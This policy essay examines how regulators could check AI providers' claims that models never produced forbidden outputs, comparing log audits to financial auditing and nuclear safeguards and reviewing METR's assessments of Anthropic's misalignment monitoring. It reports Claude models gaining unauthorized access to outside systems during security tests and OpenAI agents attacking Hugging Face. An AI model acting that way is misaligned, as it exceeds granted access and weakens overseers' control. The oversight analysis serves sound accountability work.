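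Auditing standards require reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. The standards state that an audit can miss fraud, especially when managers forge documents or collude with outsiders. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it kept billions of dollars of debt off its balance sheet, and its auditor approved the accounts. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to say so and may have to decline to give an opinion.

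### What carries over to AI

A regulator can also check an AI company's log against outputs collected elsewhere. Suppose it collects 300 Grok images at random from X and asks the company to find each one in its log. If all 300 are there, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of such images missing from the log. The result wouldn't cover images that users made in the app and never posted. For services whose outputs are private, the regulator can check the log against test requests and customers' signed receipts.

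The regulator could grade its findings as the IAEA does. A company whose log had passed testing could claim more than one whose log was untested, and a company that had deleted its outputs would get no finding about them.

Generating a forbidden image leaves far less physical evidence than enriching uranium. An enrichment plant needs a building, power and tons of uranium, and it sheds particles that inspectors can find years later. One chip can generate the image in seconds, and if somebody deletes it, an inspector who visits the data center the next day will find nothing unusual. The user who asked for the image has no reason to report it, whereas an unpaid supplier eventually complains. Accounting for computing capacity is the closest equivalent to weighing uranium, but it can rule out only large-scale generation.

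Nuclear safeguards and financial auditing both allow for small amounts. The IAEA designs its checks around quantities such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, its rough measure of what a bomb requires. An auditor can overlook a missing $500 invoice at a company that owes billions. A claim that a model never produced something allows for no exceptions, so a regulator that wants a claim it can check usually has to ask how often the model produced it, or whether it appears in a specified set of records.

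### Nine possible demands

In these examples, R is a published matching rule, F is a filter, and "you" is the regulator:

| Exact wording | Evidence required | Who can check | Remaining gap | Privacy and money cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rule R finds no match in our stored outputs for March." | The logs, a list of deletions, R's results on planted copies | An independent expert on the provider's premises | Deleted or unlogged outputs; copies that R misses | The expert may see chats; thousands of dollars for text, far more for images | Now |
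| "Our log contains all 3,000 test outputs you collected in March." | Outputs from ordinary accounts, matched to log entries | Whoever sent the tests | Deliberate omissions; random ones below about 1 in 1,000 | No users' chats; cost of the requests and staff time | Now |
| "Rule R flagged 2 of 3 million outputs drawn at random from March." | A sample the regulator draws; R's error rates | The regulator's expert | Up to about 2,400 matches per billion outputs, plus R's misses | The expert sees a de-identified sample; weeks or months of work | Now |
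| "Filter F checked every output before release in March, except during these outages." | Dated software records, counts of blocked outputs, test requests | Inspectors with internal access | Whatever F misses; outages nobody noticed | Little user data; mostly staff time | Now from records, later by attestation |
| "This image carries none of our marks and matches no fingerprint we stored in March." | A signed detector result and an archive search | Anyone for the marks, a regulator for the archive | Lost marks; images the provider never stored | Someone must share the image; very cheap | Now |
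| "Our hosted model delivered no output matching R in March." | Weights locked to an attested logging program; a search of the full log | An auditor with access to the code and log | Other copies of the weights; forged attestations | The provider keeps every output, encrypted; up to a petabyte a day for a billion images | Later, for new models |
| "With these open weights, this prompt and top-40 sampling, this exact text has zero probability." | The published weights and the rank of each token | Anyone with suitable hardware | Other prompts, settings and near-copies | No user data; a few dollars | Now |
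| "No copy of our open-weight model ever produced this." | Records from every computer that has run a copy | Nobody | Every run outside the developer's servers | Surveillance of all users | Never |
| "The model cannot produce this." | Results for every possible prompt | Nobody | Untested prompts and unlikely samples | No amount of testing is enough | Never, except as a probability for stated prompts |

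(The costs are rough estimates. The gap in the third row is the upper end of a 95% range.)

Several companies may have to answer for one open-weight model. If a cloud company hosts it, the regulator can ask the host about the hosted service's logs and filters, and ask the developer only about the weights and its own servers.

A regulator could also ask a provider to rerun a customer's request exactly to show which reply it produced, if the customer has a signed receipt for the request and the provider has kept the settings and software it used.

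It is hard to set an upper limit on even ordinary abilities through testing. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR reported that these tests could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, and that it would need to develop more hard tasks to get one (METR, 2026). A regulator that asks for proof that a model cannot do something would have a similar problem.

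### What METR learned from private evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider with private evidence can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Like a non-generation claim, this is about the absence of something hidden. Anthropic worded it as a probability, for example by calling severe and pervasive misalignment that it did not know about "very unlikely".

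In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

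But the reviewers could not confirm that severe misalignment was absent. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could examine the report closely but could not search for what it left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

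Outside readers also catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". A company makes a similar mistake if it has deleted half its logs and reports no matches for the whole period. In a March review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehavior by Claude Opus 4.6, and took this as a sign that more might have gone undetected.

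On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In November METR published a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI could automate research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

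In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says METR would fail the legal independence test for accountants, since some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's findings could still be right, and several were unwelcome to Anthropic. But a regulator shouldn't depend on access that the company can revoke, so it would need a legal right to see the evidence and publish its conclusion.

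Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose gaps in a developer's earlier search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

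That is a good record claim, because it specifies the records, the method and the result. But finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the method. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic could make the claim much stronger by planting a few hundred artificial incidents and reporting how many the scan found.

An outside investigator also depends on what the company hands over. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, some of the major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

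### Would strict demands backfire?

If a regulator required every provider to certify that its model had never produced an illegal image, a careful provider couldn't sign, because it deletes some outputs and knows its classifier makes mistakes. A reckless provider might sign anyway. If refusing would cost it $5 million in lost sales, and a false certificate carried a $10 million fine with a 5% chance of exposure, the expected fine would be only $500,000. A provider with poor records would be even less likely to be caught, because there would be less evidence to contradict it.

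The fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter that provider. But honest companies make false statements too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had certified during those months that the classifier was working without interruption, the certificate would have been false even if everyone involved believed it. Very large fines for such errors would push careful companies to leave the market or log everything their users write.

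It is reasonable to worry that such demands would push providers to log every chat, but a regulator can reduce that pressure by letting a provider search chats just before it deletes them, as the publishers asked OpenAI to do. If a model's weights are open, the developer could not certify what every copy produced even if it logged all of its own chats. Requiring that certification would therefore amount to banning the publication of weights, and legislators who want such a ban should pass one explicitly.

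Regulators also have good reason to avoid weak demands. If a company can choose the logs, the period and the matching rule, it can choose a search that finds nothing and announce that it has been cleared. A company that keeps no logs can truthfully report that it found no match. Inspections in Iraq before 1991 had this weakness, since inspectors mostly looked where Iraq had told them to.

That is a reason to be strict about the evidence, but it doesn't justify demanding a claim nobody can support. The regulator should set the rule and period before anyone knows the result, draw any sample itself, and test the search with planted copies. It should also require the company to state what it can't answer, for example: "We hold no outputs from before March 1 and do not know what the model produced then." A company would dislike publishing that sentence, so it would have some reason to keep better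 records. Penalties for false answers would then apply to statements the company could check. Companies that promptly correct honest mistakes should not be fined, because fines would give them a reason to hide gaps like the one in Anthropic's classifier.

No regulator has tried this combination, and companies might respond by keeping fewer records instead of better ones. Private services such as Meta's Incognito Chat already keep none by design, and many users value that privacy. A regulator could allow this but still require evidence about the filter, including which version ran on which dates, how many outputs it blocked, and how it performed on test requests. This would not reveal what the model wrote in private chats, but it would let the regulator check whether the company was running the safeguard it described.
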